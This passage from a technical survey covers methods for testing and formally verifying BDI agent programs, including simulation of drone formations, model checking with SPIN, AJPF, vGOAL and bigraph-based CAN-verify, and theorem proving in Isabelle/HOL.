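| No trigger | The trigger never occurs | The tests are too narrow, or the requirement is obsolete |
| Precondition not met | The trigger occurs, but never while the precondition holds | The precondition is too strict, or someone has misunderstood the agent |
| Failure | The trigger occurs and the precondition holds, but the expected behaviour does not follow | The program or the requirement is wrong |

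The first two results would count as passes in a simpler scheme, since the agent has broken no rule. Here they show the developer that the tests have not exercised the requirement. The method also identifies behaviour that no requirement covers. Rodriguez and colleagues contrast this classification with an earlier one, for the GOAL language, that describes the mistakes novice programmers make and how these show up as failures.

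### Tests that domain experts can read

Rodriguez and colleagues tried their method on a simulator that emergency planners use to study how residents respond to bushfires. The researchers wrote nine requirements, grouped into three "stories" that fire experts could read, and checked them against logs of 40 simulated residents. One requirement was that a resident whose anxiety passes a threshold must eventually start to evacuate.

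The checker reported failures in 6 of the 7,462 cases where a trigger occurred while its precondition held. All six were false alarms about the evacuation requirement. The simulation had ended before the residents had time to start evacuating, and in a longer run they all did. Such false alarms are to be expected when checking a liveness property on a finite log.

The researchers then put 35 errors into logs of correct behaviour, and the checker found them all, which is good evidence that it checks logs accurately. But they edited the logs rather than the program, so the experiment did not test whether a fault in the agent would show up during an ordinary simulation. They had also worked out the requirements with the simulator's developer after experts had already accepted the simulator.

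In a later method, developers write the tests before the program. Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff (2023), in *A Behaviour-Driven Approach for Testing Requirements via User and System Stories*, applied it to a search-and-rescue drone, with separate tests for its goals, plans, beliefs and responses to what it perceives. They measured the tests' quality by mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to the program and checks whether any test then fails. The tests ran 87% of the lines of code and detected 92% of all the changes, and 95% of the changes in code that they ran.

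One undetected change revealed a missing requirement. The drone's goal of exploring an area should succeed once the drone believes it has explored more than 95% of it. The tool replaced this success condition with "true", so the goal succeeded at once, yet every test still passed. The developers had written a requirement for when the goal should succeed but none for when it should remain unachieved. After they added one, the tests detected the change.

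The mutation tool changes the Java code generated from the BDI program, so it cannot easily make changes that would be simple in the BDI program itself, such as altering the order in which the agent considers its plans. A high mutation score is therefore weak evidence that the tests would detect mistakes in plan selection.

### Testing in a simulator

A simulator lets developers test the complete agent program in situations that would be dangerous or expensive to create. It can also control the scheduling, which the ground tests of the Remote Agent did not. Baiardi and colleagues' simulation study, published in February 2026, used discrete-event simulation, in which a virtual clock jumps from one event to the next. They connected JaKtA, their BDI platform, to a simulator called Alchemist so that the same agent code could run in simulation and in operation. The agents get the time, random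 numbers and messages through an interface that the simulator controls, so a developer can replay a failed run exactly.

In their experiment, a leader drone flew in a circle while 16 followers tried to keep an evenly spaced ring around it. The researchers varied how much of the reasoning cycle the simulator treated as a single event, and repeated each experiment 100 times from different starting positions. These were the results when every drone ran one cycle per second on average, with no random variation in timing.

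| One simulated event | What the simulator can interleave | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A full cycle of every drone | nothing, because all drones stay in step | the ring holds |
| A full cycle of one drone | whole cycles | the ring holds |
| One phase of one drone's cycle (sensing, deliberating or acting) | individual phases | large position errors |

Only the third setting allows for a drone acting on outdated information because it deliberated too long. The ring held in this setting too at two cycles per second. When the researchers added moderate variation to the timing, one cycle per second was too slow even in the second setting. With more variation, the second and third settings gave different results even at two cycles per second.

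A developer who used either of the first two settings might therefore approve a program that fails in the air. This matters in practice because Jason's own simulation mode runs one full cycle of every agent at each step, as in the first setting. The experiment shows that a coarse simulation can hide such a fault, but it does not show how common these faults are, because Baiardi and colleagues deliberately wrote a simple program that relied on the drones staying in step.

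The researchers also ran the same code outside the simulator, with each agent on its own thread. The position errors persisted, which they take as confirming the most detailed simulation. The match is hard to assess because faster cycles had reduced the errors in the simulation, and the paper does not report how many cycles per second these agents completed, only that they ran as fast as the computer allowed.

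No real drones flew in the study, and even the threaded run simulated the drones' movement and communication in software. A developer would have to measure how quickly and regularly the program runs on the drone's hardware before relying on the result that two cycles per second are enough.

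## How does model checking of the agent's own program work?

Unlike testing, model checking covers every run, provided the agent has a finite number of states and a computer can search them all. Researchers first applied it to BDI agents by translating the program into the input language of an existing model checker. Later they ran the program itself inside a machine that can return to each choice and try the alternatives, a method called program model checking.

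### Translating AgentSpeak for SPIN

In *Model Checking AgentSpeak* (2003), Bordini, Fisher and colleagues translated AgentSpeak programs into Promela, the input language of the SPIN model checker, which found the errors in the Remote Agent. Their overview of the method, *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, describes what the translation could handle.

Promela requires a fixed size for every data structure, so the translation accepts only a restricted language called AgentSpeak(F), where F stands for finite. The developer has to state the maximum number of beliefs, waiting events, messages and plans in progress that an agent can have. If the agent exceeds a limit during the search, an assertion fails and the check stops, so a limit that is too low does not cause a false pass.

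AgentSpeak(F) has no structured terms, and a sub-goal cannot return a value to the plan that posted it, although the programmer can pass the value through the belief base. The omission of plan failure, which the researchers left to future work, is more serious because a developer could not use the translation to check how an agent recovers when a plan fails.

The model also fixes most of the agent's choices. By default, the agent handles events in order of arrival, takes the first applicable plan in the program text, and advances its intentions in turn. SPIN explores every possible interleaving of different agents' steps, but only one schedule for the intentions within each agent. The check could therefore miss a race condition between an agent's own tasks, such as the one in the sampling drone. The developer can replace the scheduling code, but has to think to do it.

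### A plausible requirement that was false

The overview's example has two robots on a 5 × 5 grid. Robot r1 looks for rubbish and carries it to robot r2, which stands at an incinerator and burns it. The rubbish lies in random places, and r1's arm may miss a piece up to twice before picking it up.

The model checker exposed a programming mistake in an early version. One plan had an empty context condition, so r1 behaved inconsistently if it passed a second piece of rubbish while carrying the first. The checker also refuted a requirement that had looked obviously true:

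□(Bel r1 garbage(r1) → ◇ garbage(r2))

The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". The requirement is that whenever r1 believes there is rubbish at its own position, there will eventually be rubbish at r2's position, the incinerator. Suppose r1 drops the last piece there, and r2 burns it before r1 updates its beliefs. Then r1 still believes there is rubbish where it stands, but no more will ever reach the incinerator. The requirement fails because it doesn't account for out-of-date beliefs.

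SPIN checked another property in 66 seconds, searching 333,413 states. The researchers also translated the program into Java and checked it with Java PathFinder (JPF), a model checker for Java, which took 18 hours and 49 minutes to search 236,946 states. When the researchers put the rubbish in fixed places, the times fell to 5 seconds for SPIN and 77 seconds for JPF. JPF was slower mainly because it executes compiled Java code, whereas a Promela model leaves out most of the detail. These figures are about twenty years old, and the version of JPF was already out of date at the time.

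### Running the program in a machine that can go back

The Promela model is not the program that an agent runs in operation, and every other agent language would have needed its own translation. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues therefore built a two-part system, described in *Model checking agent programming languages* (2011). The Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL) is a Java toolkit for writing interpreters for BDI languages. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a version of Java PathFinder that checks an agent program while such an interpreter runs it.

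Developers have used AJPF mostly with Gwendolen, a BDI language that came out of the early design work on the toolkit. Its plans have the same three parts as those in CAN. This one belongs to a rescue robot:

```
+!free(human) : { B human(X,Y), B at(X,Y), ~B clear }  ←  lift(rubble)
```

The robot lifts rubble if it has the goal of freeing someone, believes that it is at the person's position, and does not believe that the rubble is clear. It keeps selecting plans for the goal until it believes that the person is free.

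A check proceeds as follows.

1. The developer supplies the agent program, a model of the environment written in Java, and a property.
2. AJPF negates the property and turns the result into an automaton, a small machine that accepts exactly those runs that violate the property.
3. A scheduler picks one of the agents that are awake, and the interpreter executes one full reasoning cycle for it.
4. AJPF looks up the facts that the property mentions, such as whether the agent now believes it is at home, and moves the automaton on accordingly.
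5. If the run could have continued in another way, because another agent could have gone first or the environment could have delivered different information, AJPF saves the state and comes back to it later.
6. If AJPF reaches a combination of program state and automaton state that it has met before, it stops following that run and backtracks.
7. If it finds a run that the automaton accepts, that run is a counterexample. If it exhausts all the alternatives without finding one, the property holds on every run.

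*Model Checking AORTA* (2015) explains that AJPF builds the combination of program and automaton as it goes, so it can start looking for a violation without first building the whole graph.

The go-home agent walks back to the office after each failure and tries the train again. The property to check is that the agent eventually believes it is at home, so the automaton accepts any run on which it never believes this. If the environment model reports a delayed train, the agent walks to the station, walks back, and posts the goal again with the same beliefs as before. AJPF detects that this state has occurred before, so it has found a loop on which the agent never gets home.

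The search ends only if AJPF can detect repeated states. If the interpreter kept a counter of completed cycles, for example, no two states would be equal. Programmers can mark such variables so that AJPF ignores them when it compares states, but they must be sure that the agent's behaviour does not depend on them.

To save time, AJPF normally evaluates the property only at the end of a reasoning cycle, so it can miss a condition that becomes true and then false again within one cycle. Unless the developer overrides the toolkit's defaults, an agent advances the first intention in its queue and takes the first applicable plan. As with SPIN, the check then covers only one policy for ordering an agent's tasks, rather than every order that a language such as CAN allows.

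### Properties about beliefs, goals and intentions

AJPF's property language adds five operators to the usual temporal ones. Since G stands for a goal and A for an action, the language uses □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". A property must hold on every run.

| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| B(agent, f) | f follows from the agent's beliefs |
| G(agent, f) | f is one of the agent's goals |
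| I(agent, f) | f is one of its goals, and it has selected a plan for it |
| A(agent, f) | the last action that changed the environment was f, by this agent |
| P(f) | f holds in the environment model |

A safety property for a car with automatic cruise control is

□(A(car, accelerate) → B(car, safe))

In words, whenever the car accelerates, it believes that it is a safe distance behind the car in front.

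A liveness property for a robot that searches collapsed buildings is

□(B(searcher, found) → ◇B(searcher, sent_position))

In words, whenever the robot believes it has found someone, it will eventually believe that it has sent the person's position to a second robot, which lifts rubble.

The operator for intentions is useful when success does not depend on the agent alone. There may be more rubble than the lifting robot can move, so a developer cannot prove that it will free a trapped person. The developer can still prove that once the robot believes someone is trapped, it eventually either intends to free that person or believes the person is free.

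The language cannot express what one agent believes about another's beliefs. It also has no variables, so a developer who wants to cover every square of a grid has to write a separate condition for each.

### Satellites that had already passed their tests

These properties come from *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013), which also covers a more realistic program that controls satellites flying in formation. Its programmers did not write it with verification in mind. Each satellite has thrusters on three axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines, so the agent can switch lines if one breaks. The developers had tested the program in simulation, using a "gremlin" agent that broke hardware at chosen moments, and in a physical test facility, where they could push the satellites off course by hand.

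Model checking still found situations that the program did not handle. In one, the agent had already aborted its manoeuvre when news of another broken thruster arrived. In another, a thruster reported a fault again after the agent had repaired it. The researchers added plans for these cases. This is good evidence that model checking finds faults that careful testing misses, especially those that depend on information arriving in an unusual order.

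AJPF found them because it explored every combination of beliefs and messages that the agent could receive after each action. The environment model picked these inputs at random instead of simulating orbits or engines. With n independent yes-or-no inputs, there are 2ⁿ combinations after every action, so ten inputs give 1,024.

In an environment like this, simple liveness properties fail, because on some runs the satellite's planning software never returns a route. The researchers therefore wrote their assumptions into the property. One assumption was that planning succeeds:

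□(A(satellite, request_plan) → ◇B(satellite, have_plan))

They then checked that the satellite eventually believes it is keeping its position if this assumption and a similar one about carrying out the route both hold. Readers can see which assumptions the result depends on, which would be harder if they were hidden in a simulator's code.

| What the researchers proved | Faults included | States | Time in 2013 |
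|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite reaches its position, if planning and movement succeed | none | 33 | 10 s |
| It reaches its position or believes a thruster is broken, if planning succeeds | any of three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min |
| It reaches its position, if planning, movement and repairs succeed | one thruster | 2,890 | 7 min |
| The leader comes to believe that four satellites have formed a line, if they all respond | none | 1,381 | 18 min |
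| The leader gets them from a square into a line, if they all respond | none | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min |

"Reaches" here means that the satellite comes to believe it is keeping its position. The times are for a two-core laptop and are now out of date, though a faster computer would still have to search the same states. The number of states predicts the time poorly, because AJPF has to execute the agent's reasoning to generate each new state, and that reasoning is much slower in some programs than in others.

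The third result covers failures of one thruster only. When the researchers added the corresponding assumptions for the other two, the property's automaton became too large to build in a reasonable time. Complicated assumptions therefore add to the computation needed, regardless of the program's size.

To keep the checks manageable, the researchers examined the leader satellite and its followers separately. They read the followers' code to find out which messages the leader could receive, and supplied those at random. The results therefore do not cover corrupted messages or a hostile satellite.

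Dennis, Fisher and Webster's *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* (2013) addresses the slowness by having AJPF generate the graph of states and pass it to SPIN or to PRISM, a checker that can also handle probabilities. Generating the graph is still slow, so the gain is clearest when a developer generates it once and checks many properties on it.

### From beliefs to facts

The search robot shows how far a result about beliefs can be from a result about the world. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square of a 3 × 3 grid. But the robot's plan for moving to a new square is

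```
+at(X,Y), move_to(X,Y)
```

The agent adds the belief that it is in the new square before it sends the command to move, so the property would hold even if the robot never moved.

To reach a conclusion about the world, the researchers added three assumptions:

1. The robot believes it sees a person exactly when they are in the same square.
2. The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
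3. The person stays in one square.

A separate logic program proved from these assumptions and the property AJPF had checked that the robot eventually finds the person. The proof fails without the third assumption, because the person could keep moving into squares the robot has already searched. The second assumption, taken literally, is briefly false even when the robot works perfectly, because the belief changes before the robot moves.

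The cruise-control study divides the work in a similar way. Other researchers had already proved that cars do not collide if each accelerates only when a formula based on positions, speeds, braking and reaction times gives a safe distance. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also tries to reach the speed limit, obeys the driver and follows the British rules on overtaking. They then proved that, even with these extra goals, the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe and changes lane only when it believes doing so is safe. They assumed that the software calculating the safe distance is correct.

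AJPF also explored cases in which the driver appeared to brake and accelerate at once, which a faulty sensor could produce. Passing under such a broad range of inputs is a stronger result than passing in a realistic simulation, but after a failure the developer has to work out whether the counterexample could ever happen.

Later projects have used the same tools on other machines. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) uses a Gwendolen agent and AJPF. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) uses AJPF to check the guarantees that an inspection robot's decision-making part makes to its other parts.

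### GOAL and vGOAL

GOAL agents have no plan library, so a model checker has fewer half-finished plans to track. Dennis and colleagues wrote an AIL interpreter for GOAL in about two weeks. Other researchers built a model checker directly on a GOAL interpreter but tried it only on single agents.

*Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) describes a variant of GOAL designed for model checking. In vGOAL, the developer lists the finite set of values that each variable can take. Each agent has a queue of goals and works only on the first until it achieves it. Its decisions depend only on its beliefs, its current goal and the messages it receives. These restrictions keep each state small, but they also prevent an agent from pursuing two of its own goals at once, so vGOAL avoids the problem of interleaved intentions by not allowing them.

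The translator uses vGOAL's own interpreter to work out what each agent may do next in each state. When it reaches a state again, it reuses the earlier answer. It then passes the finished graph to NuSMV, an established model checker, or to Storm, which handles probabilities. Yang and Holvoet prove on paper that the graph matches the meaning of the vGOAL program, assuming that the interpreter implements the language correctly.

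The test case is a warehouse in which three robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to one drop-off station. The robots compete for permission to enter each location, and any action can fail. The safety requirements concern battery levels and the robots' positions. The NuSMV times below were measured on a 2020 laptop.

| Deliveries per robot | States | Time to generate the graph | Time to check it |
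|---|---|---|---|
| 1, all from the same station | 1,799 | 90 s | 2 s |
| 2, all from the same station | 8,484 | 18 min | 28 s |
| 2, from both stations | 22,572 | 1 h 45 min | 4 min |
| 3, from both stations | 45,743 | 6 h 57 min | 24 min |

The last row has 25 times as many states as the first and takes nearly 290 times as long in total. As with AJPF, almost all of that time is spent running the agents' reasoning to generate the graph, so a faster model checker would not help much.

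Yang and Holvoet also offer a shortcut for finding errors. They check the last case in parts, first each robot alone with its three deliveries, and then the three robots together with every combination of one delivery each. These 11 small checks take 25 minutes in total. Any error found this way is real, but finding none doesn't rule out errors in the full system, such as one that arises only when a robot on its second delivery meets another on its third.

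The liveness property in the main experiments is also weak. Yang and Holvoet describe it as requiring at least one run on which no errors happen and the robots achieve all their goals. A system that jams on every other run would satisfy this. The formula they gave NuSMV is weaker still:

E[G(no_errors → E[F all_done])]

The inner part requires only that some path leads to completion, even if that path passes through errors, whereas the formula given to Storm rules errors out.

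### Is it really the code that will run?

AJPF has an advantage over the SPIN translation because it checks the program that will run in operation, as Luckcuck and colleagues recommend. Nobody has to write a separate model or update it whenever the program changes, and a mistake in such a model cannot hide a mistake in the program.

The proof holds only if the developer deploys the agent on the same interpreter used for checking. The AIL toolkit's designers optimised it for fast checking rather than fast execution, so a developer may prefer another platform in operation. If that platform chooses intentions or plans in a different order, the proof no longer applies. AJPF can also check only a single program on a single machine. If the agents will run on several computers, the developer has to imitate the network in the environment model.

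That environment model is the part of the check most open to human error. For the satellites, the researchers read through the code that turns sensor readings into beliefs and listed the possible inputs by hand. AJPF explores every combination of the listed inputs, but it doesn't explore any input the researchers missed. The researchers also assumed that the agent reasons instantaneously, so new information could arrive only when it acted. Their check would therefore miss a fault that appears only if a thruster breaks while the agent is deliberating. Timing of this kind caused the errors in Baiardi and colleagues' simulated ring of drones.

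Restricting properties to beliefs brings a less obvious trap. AJPF's belief operator applies only to simple statements, so a developer cannot directly require the agent to believe that it is *not* too close to something. The natural substitute is

□¬B(robot, too_close)

But a robot whose distance sensor has failed satisfies this property, since it never comes to believe that it is too close. The cruise-control property is better designed because it allows the car to accelerate only if the agent believes the distance is safe. If the sensor fails and that belief lapses, the car must not accelerate.

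Finally, the result depends on how the interpreter implements the agent language. The MCAPL project, which developed AJPF, aimed to provide "provably correct" translations from existing agent languages, according to its own page, *Model Checking Agent Programming Languages*. In 2011, Dennis and colleagues acknowledged that they had implemented a variant of GOAL and had not proved it equivalent to the published language, though they thought a proof was feasible.

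AJPF would still detect some interpreter faults, because the interpreter runs as part of the program being checked. If it executed a plan's steps in the wrong order and the car accelerated without believing it was safe, AJPF would report a violation. But AJPF determines what an agent believes with the same code that the agent uses to test its context conditions. If that code wrongly derived from the car's data that the distance was safe, the car would accelerate, and AJPF would find that the property held.

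## What is gained by verifying the rules of the language?

If the retrieval drone's engine and sensors both malfunction, two plans are applicable, one that flies the drone home and one that parks it. The CAN rules allow either, but an interpreter that always takes the first applicable plan in the program text will send the drone home every time. If AJPF checks the program on that interpreter, it never examines the plan that parks the drone. The developer has no evidence about what happens if someone swaps the two plans in the file or moves the program to a platform that chooses differently.

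*CAN-verify* (Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues, 2023) raises this point about Gwendolen. Languages that look alike can also give the same program different meanings. Archibald and colleagues note that CAN stops a plan as soon as its goal's success condition holds, whereas Gwendolen carries out a sub-goal's plan to the end. If the sub-goal is to fill a tank and the last step of its plan is "close valve", Gwendolen closes the valve, but CAN stops when the tank is full and leaves the valve open.

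Archibald and colleagues check the rules of CAN instead of an interpreter. A property that holds on every run the rules permit also holds on any platform that follows them, whatever order it chooses for intentions and plans. However, a fault that appears under the rules may never occur on a particular platform, because the platform's policy for choosing intentions and plans may avoid the runs that lead to it. Similarly, if the check shows only that some run succeeds, the platform may never take that run. The platform must also follow the rules for the results to apply. Jason gives up on a goal in cases where CAN would try another plan, so a developer can't apply a result about CAN's failure handling to a Jason program.

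### Bigraphs

To search every run, the researchers needed the rules in a form a computer can execute. They used bigraphs, a kind of diagram devised by the computer scientist Robin Milner.

A bigraph combines nesting, which records what is inside what, with links, which connect items wherever they are. In the paper's introductory example, rooms contain people and people hold phones. A link joins all the phones on the same call, even if they are in different rooms.

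A bigraph shows a system at one moment. The modeller describes how the system can change by writing reaction rules, each consisting of a pattern and a replacement. The software looks for the pattern in the current bigraph, replaces that part and leaves the rest unchanged. One rule in the phone example connects a disconnected phone to a phone in another room. Another copies one phone's contents to a second phone if neither contains a lock. The modeller can also give rules priorities, so that a rule applies only when no higher-priority rule does. Applying the rules in every possible way produces a transition system whose states are bigraphs.

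Other researchers had encoded agent languages in Maude, a system that rewrites formulas instead of diagrams. Archibald and colleagues cite a comparison for GOAL in which the Maude version was too slow even for toy examples.

### An agent in four regions

The model of a CAN agent has four separate regions. For the drone that samples dust and takes photographs, they start as follows.

| Region | Contents at the start |
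|---|---|
| Beliefs | ram free, storage free |
| Desires | the event e_init |
| Intentions | nothing |
| Plans | three sets of plans, one for each event |

When the agent adopts an event, a reaction rule moves the event from the desires to the intentions. A link connects each event to the plans that respond to it, so the agent doesn't have to search the plan library by name. This reduces the risk that a misspelt name leaves an event without a plan.

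Items side by side in a bigraph have no order, so the encoding nests plan bodies. For P₁ ; P₂, it puts P₂ inside a marker that means "next". It does the same for P₁ ▷ P₂, where P₂ is the backup. The original program can always be recovered from the bigraph.

### One rule becomes several rewrites

The CAN rule for actions tests the precondition and updates the belief base in a single line. Bigraphs have no built-in operations on sets, so the model has to spell out both steps.

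Suppose the action "start car" requires the belief "car works", removes "engine off" and adds "engine on". The agent begins with the beliefs "car works" and "engine off".

1. A rewrite places a copy of the precondition in the beliefs region, inside an item called Check.
2. Further rewrites compare Check with the beliefs. They find "car works" in both, delete it from Check, see that Check is now empty, and mark the action as permitted.
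3. Another rewrite deletes the action from the intention and moves its two lists of changes to the beliefs region.
4. The last rewrites work through the lists until "engine off" has gone, "engine on" has appeared and both lists are empty.

The sequence takes eight rewrites for this action. The rewrites on beliefs have the highest priority, so no other task can act on a half-updated belief base.

If "car works" is missing, step 2 marks the action as failed. The mark moves up the goal-plan tree until it reaches a backup form, where another rewrite discards the failed plan and tries the backup. This makes explicit how the agent discovers the failure, which the CAN rules leave out. Their recovery rule applies when P₁ "cannot step", but an interpreter has to attempt the step to find that out.

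### What the faithfulness theorem covers

Archibald and colleagues prove 18 lemmas, each covering one CAN rule or a closely related pair, and combine them into a theorem:

*For each step that a CAN agent can take, a finite sequence of rewrites leads from the bigraph of the state before the step to the bigraph of the state after it.*

The model therefore includes every run that CAN permits. If model checking shows that no run of the model reaches a bad state, no run of the CAN program does either. The SPIN translation of AgentSpeak had no such proof.

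The theorem does not establish that CAN permits every run in the model. The researchers argue, rule by rule, that the intermediate states add no new choices, but concurrency appears to be an exception. Under the published rules, P₁ ‖ P₂ can take a step if either branch can, so a blocked branch waits, but in the model the pair fails as soon as the agent tries a blocked branch.

If the drone collects dust before selecting its photography plan, memory is no longer free and the plan isn't applicable. Under the published rules, the drone can finish with the dust, free the memory and then select the plan. In the model, it may try the photography branch too early, fail and drop the whole intention. Extra runs like this can't hide a violation of a "never" property, but they can produce false alarms. A developer should trace a reported failure back to the CAN rules before changing the program.

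The proof is also on paper, and no computer has checked it. It covers only the reaction rules as the paper states them, so a developer still relies on BigraphER, which applies the rules, and PRISM, the model checker that searches the result. The researchers found that priorities made it hard to tell which rule could apply when, which led to subtle bugs.

### The four drone designs

The researchers built transition systems for their four drone programs on a laptop and exported them to PRISM.

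| Design | States | Transitions | Time to build | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless patrol | 239 | 287 | 7.3 s | 0.08 s |
| Dust and photographs, one intention | 731 | 879 | 20.5 s | 0.01 s |
| Dust and photographs, two intentions | 856 | 1,074 | 15.1 s | not checked |
| Retrieval with contingency plans | 644 | 922 | 80.0 s | 0.002 s |

As with AJPF and vGOAL, building the transition system takes almost all the time, but here that time depends on the size of the program as well as the number of states. The retrieval drone takes about 0.12 seconds per state, seven times as long as the drone with two intentions, because it has more plans. Each bigraph contains the whole plan library, so BigraphER has a larger bigraph to search for matches at every step. A newer matching method has made such searches more than a hundred times faster on other kinds of model.

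There are only about 1.2 to 1.4 transitions per state, so most states have a single successor. In many states, the agent is partway through checking or updating its beliefs, which complicates writing properties. The operator X refers to the next state of the model, which may come in the middle of a belief check rather than after the agent's next step. A developer who wrote "after driving, the agent believes in the next state that it is at the venue" would therefore get the wrong answer. The drone properties needed no adjustment because removing a finished intention takes only one rewrite.

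Intermediate states can also affect properties without X. When a robot moves from floor 1 to floor 2, the model deletes one belief and adds the other in separate rewrites. Other tasks can't act on the state in between, but the model checker still checks it, and might report that the robot at some point believes it is on both floors or on neither. Archibald and colleagues suggest marking the internal rewrites as instantaneous so that they do not appear in the transition system.

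### What the model leaves out

The model excludes plans that post their own event, directly or through other plans, because these could produce infinitely many states. It therefore cannot include the go-home agent's failure plan, which posts "go home" again. Declarative goals can still repeat a plan, because execution returns to an earlier state if the beliefs haven't changed.

Beliefs are propositional, meaning that each is a single fact with no variables. A programmer cannot write "floor X is dirty" and has to list "floor 1 is dirty", "floor 2 is dirty" and so on. Conditions can join facts with "and" but not with "or". The patrol drone stops flying when there is harsh weather or the battery is low, so the encoding uses a third fact to represent the combined condition. The modeller has to keep the three facts consistent. If an action added "battery low" but not the combined fact, the drone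 would keep patrolling.

The drone programs are also small. The largest has eight plans, and none takes more than 80 seconds to build. They show that the method works, but not how well it scales to industrial-sized programs.

An executable model can also be used to test changes to the language itself. For example, a researcher can compare the two published versions of CAN's recovery rule by replacing one reaction rule and running the same programs again. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) gives each event an identifier and links it to the intention that handles it. A developer can then check whether a particular task, such as retrieval, is blocked, which plain CAN does not allow when several intentions are under way.

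### CAN-verify

Few agent programmers would want to write reaction rules or temporal formulas, so CAN-verify generates them. The programmer supplies a text file with the agent's initial beliefs, external events, plans and actions, and may add a second file of requirements. The tool translates the program into bigraphs, uses BigraphER to explore every run, and passes the result to PRISM.

Before doing so, it reports simple mistakes: syntax errors, a plan used where a belief should be, actions the programmer never defined, and events that no plan handles. It can also warn when an event has fewer or more plans than a limit set by the programmer.

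It then always checks whether the task succeeds on every run, succeeds on some run, fails on every run, and fails on some run. If the task succeeds on some runs and fails on others, the outcome depends on choices that the program leaves open. If none of these four properties holds, the task never ends, which is right for a patrol drone but not for a delivery.

The programmer can add requirements in English, such as "In all possible executions, eventually the belief at_venue holds". The wording must match one of the tool's patterns exactly. Xu and colleagues list two patterns, one for checking that a belief eventually holds on every run and one for checking that it eventually holds on at least one. A programmer can use the second to check that a belief never holds, since that is true if the tool answers "no". But these patterns cannot express an order of events or a condition that must keep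 recurring.

Xu and colleagues tried the tool on the sampling drone, with these actions.

| Action | Requires | Removes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| collect dust | ram free | ram free | nothing |
| analyse | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| send back | storage free | nothing | ram free, storage free |
| focus camera | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| save shots | storage free | storage free | nothing |
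| zip shots | ram free | nothing | ram free, storage free |

The simple checks find nothing wrong, but the model checker reports that the drone does not always complete its task. In the paper's account, the programmer has to guess why and suspects a race condition. They replace "dust ‖ photo" with "dust ; photo", run the tool again and see that the task now always succeeds.

The table shows that this fault is real, not a false alarm caused by how the model treats blocked branches. If the drone collects dust and saves its shots before sending back or zipping anything, it has no free memory or storage. "Send back" needs storage and "zip shots" needs memory, so each task waits forever for the other. Of the 20 possible orders of the six actions, 15 end this way. In four of the other five, "send back" comes before "save shots". In the fifth, the drone finishes all its photography before it collects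 any dust, which works because zipping the shots frees the storage.

The table also shows a kind of mistake the tool cannot detect. According to the drone's description, the analysis writes its results to storage, but the action "analyse" changes no beliefs. The tool's result is correct for the program as written, and only someone who knows the drone can notice that the program doesn't match it.

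A second example is a robot that cleans and inspects a two-storey building. The tool confirms that the robot's patrol always succeeds, and the programmer can list several sets of initial beliefs to check, such as the robot starting on either floor. The patrol's success condition requires only that both floors have been inspected, although Xu and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee of successful cleaning. Suppose the robot starts on floor 1 and floor 2 is dirty but already inspected. The robot finishes floor 1, counts the patrol as a success and leaves floor 2 dirty. To rule this out, the programmer would have to add a requirement that both floors are eventually clean and include that starting point in the list.

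To see how the tool scales, the researchers increased the number of floors to 20. The time to build the transition system rose exponentially, from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours. The robot has only one task, so interleaving cannot be the cause. Xu and colleagues consider a few hours acceptable for a tool that developers use at design time, and for 20 floors it probably is. At the same rate of growth, 30 floors would take about a week. Their evaluation measured only computing time, so it is still unclear whether programmers with no training in logic can use the tool successfully.

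### Proofs that a computer checks

Theorem proving avoids listing states. A proof assistant is a program in which a person writes a proof, usually with some automatic help, and a small trusted core checks every step. *On using Theorem Proving for Cognitive Agent-oriented Programming* (Jensen, Hindriks and Villadsen, 2021) argues that agent programs suit this approach because they are short relative to the complexity of the decisions they make. Proofs about large conventional programs take so much work that developers have mostly reserved them for specialised cases.

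De Boer and colleagues designed GOAL, a language without a plan library, together with a logic for proving its programs correct. In *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (2022), Jensen rebuilt such a logic in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The logic covers the agent's beliefs and goals, how actions change them, and temporal properties of the agent's runs. Jensen also proved that the logic is sound, meaning that anything a developer proves with it is true of every run of the agent.

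The basic statement is a Hoare triple, written {φ} a {ψ}. It means that if φ holds and the agent attempts action a, then ψ holds afterwards. An action that the agent cannot execute at that moment changes nothing.

For a safety property, the developer proves that it holds at the start and that no action breaks it. For a liveness property, the developer proves a series of steps of the form "φ ensures ψ", each of which requires two things:

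1. Every action, attempted when φ holds and ψ does not, either leaves φ true or makes ψ true.
2. At least one action, attempted in that situation, makes ψ true.

If the agent keeps attempting all its actions, it must eventually attempt the one that makes ψ true, and φ will still hold when it does.

Jensen's example is an agent that fetches a block from a room and delivers it to a dropzone. It has five actions.

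| Action | Possible when the agent | Effect on its beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| go to room | believes it is in the dropzone and not that it is holding a block | in the room |
| go to block | believes it is in the room, and not that it is at a block or holding one | at the block |
| pick up | believes it is at a block and not that it is holding one | holding the block |
| go to dropzone | believes it is in the room and holding a block | in the dropzone |
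| put down | believes it is in the dropzone and holding a block | block collected |

The theorem is that whenever the agent believes it is in the dropzone, has the goal of collecting a block, and doesn't believe it is at a block or holding one, it will eventually believe that it has collected the block. The proof has five steps, one for each action, and each step covers all five actions, for a total of 25 cases. In the step from the room to the block, for example, "go to block" has the required effect, and the other four actions are impossible and change nothing.

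Jensen also had to prove that the description of the actions contains no contradiction, because any statement follows from contradictory assumptions, including the statement that the agent succeeds.

### Why the number of states matters less

The 25 cases cover every combination of beliefs that fits the conditions, without listing any of them. Suppose the agent also kept track of which of 40 lights were on. The lights have 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion, and a model checker that had to allow for all of them could not visit each one. The five steps of the proof would stay the same, because none of them involves the lights. Slicing partly solves this problem for model checkers by removing the parts of a program that cannot affect the property, but it helps only when the extra facts are irrelevant.

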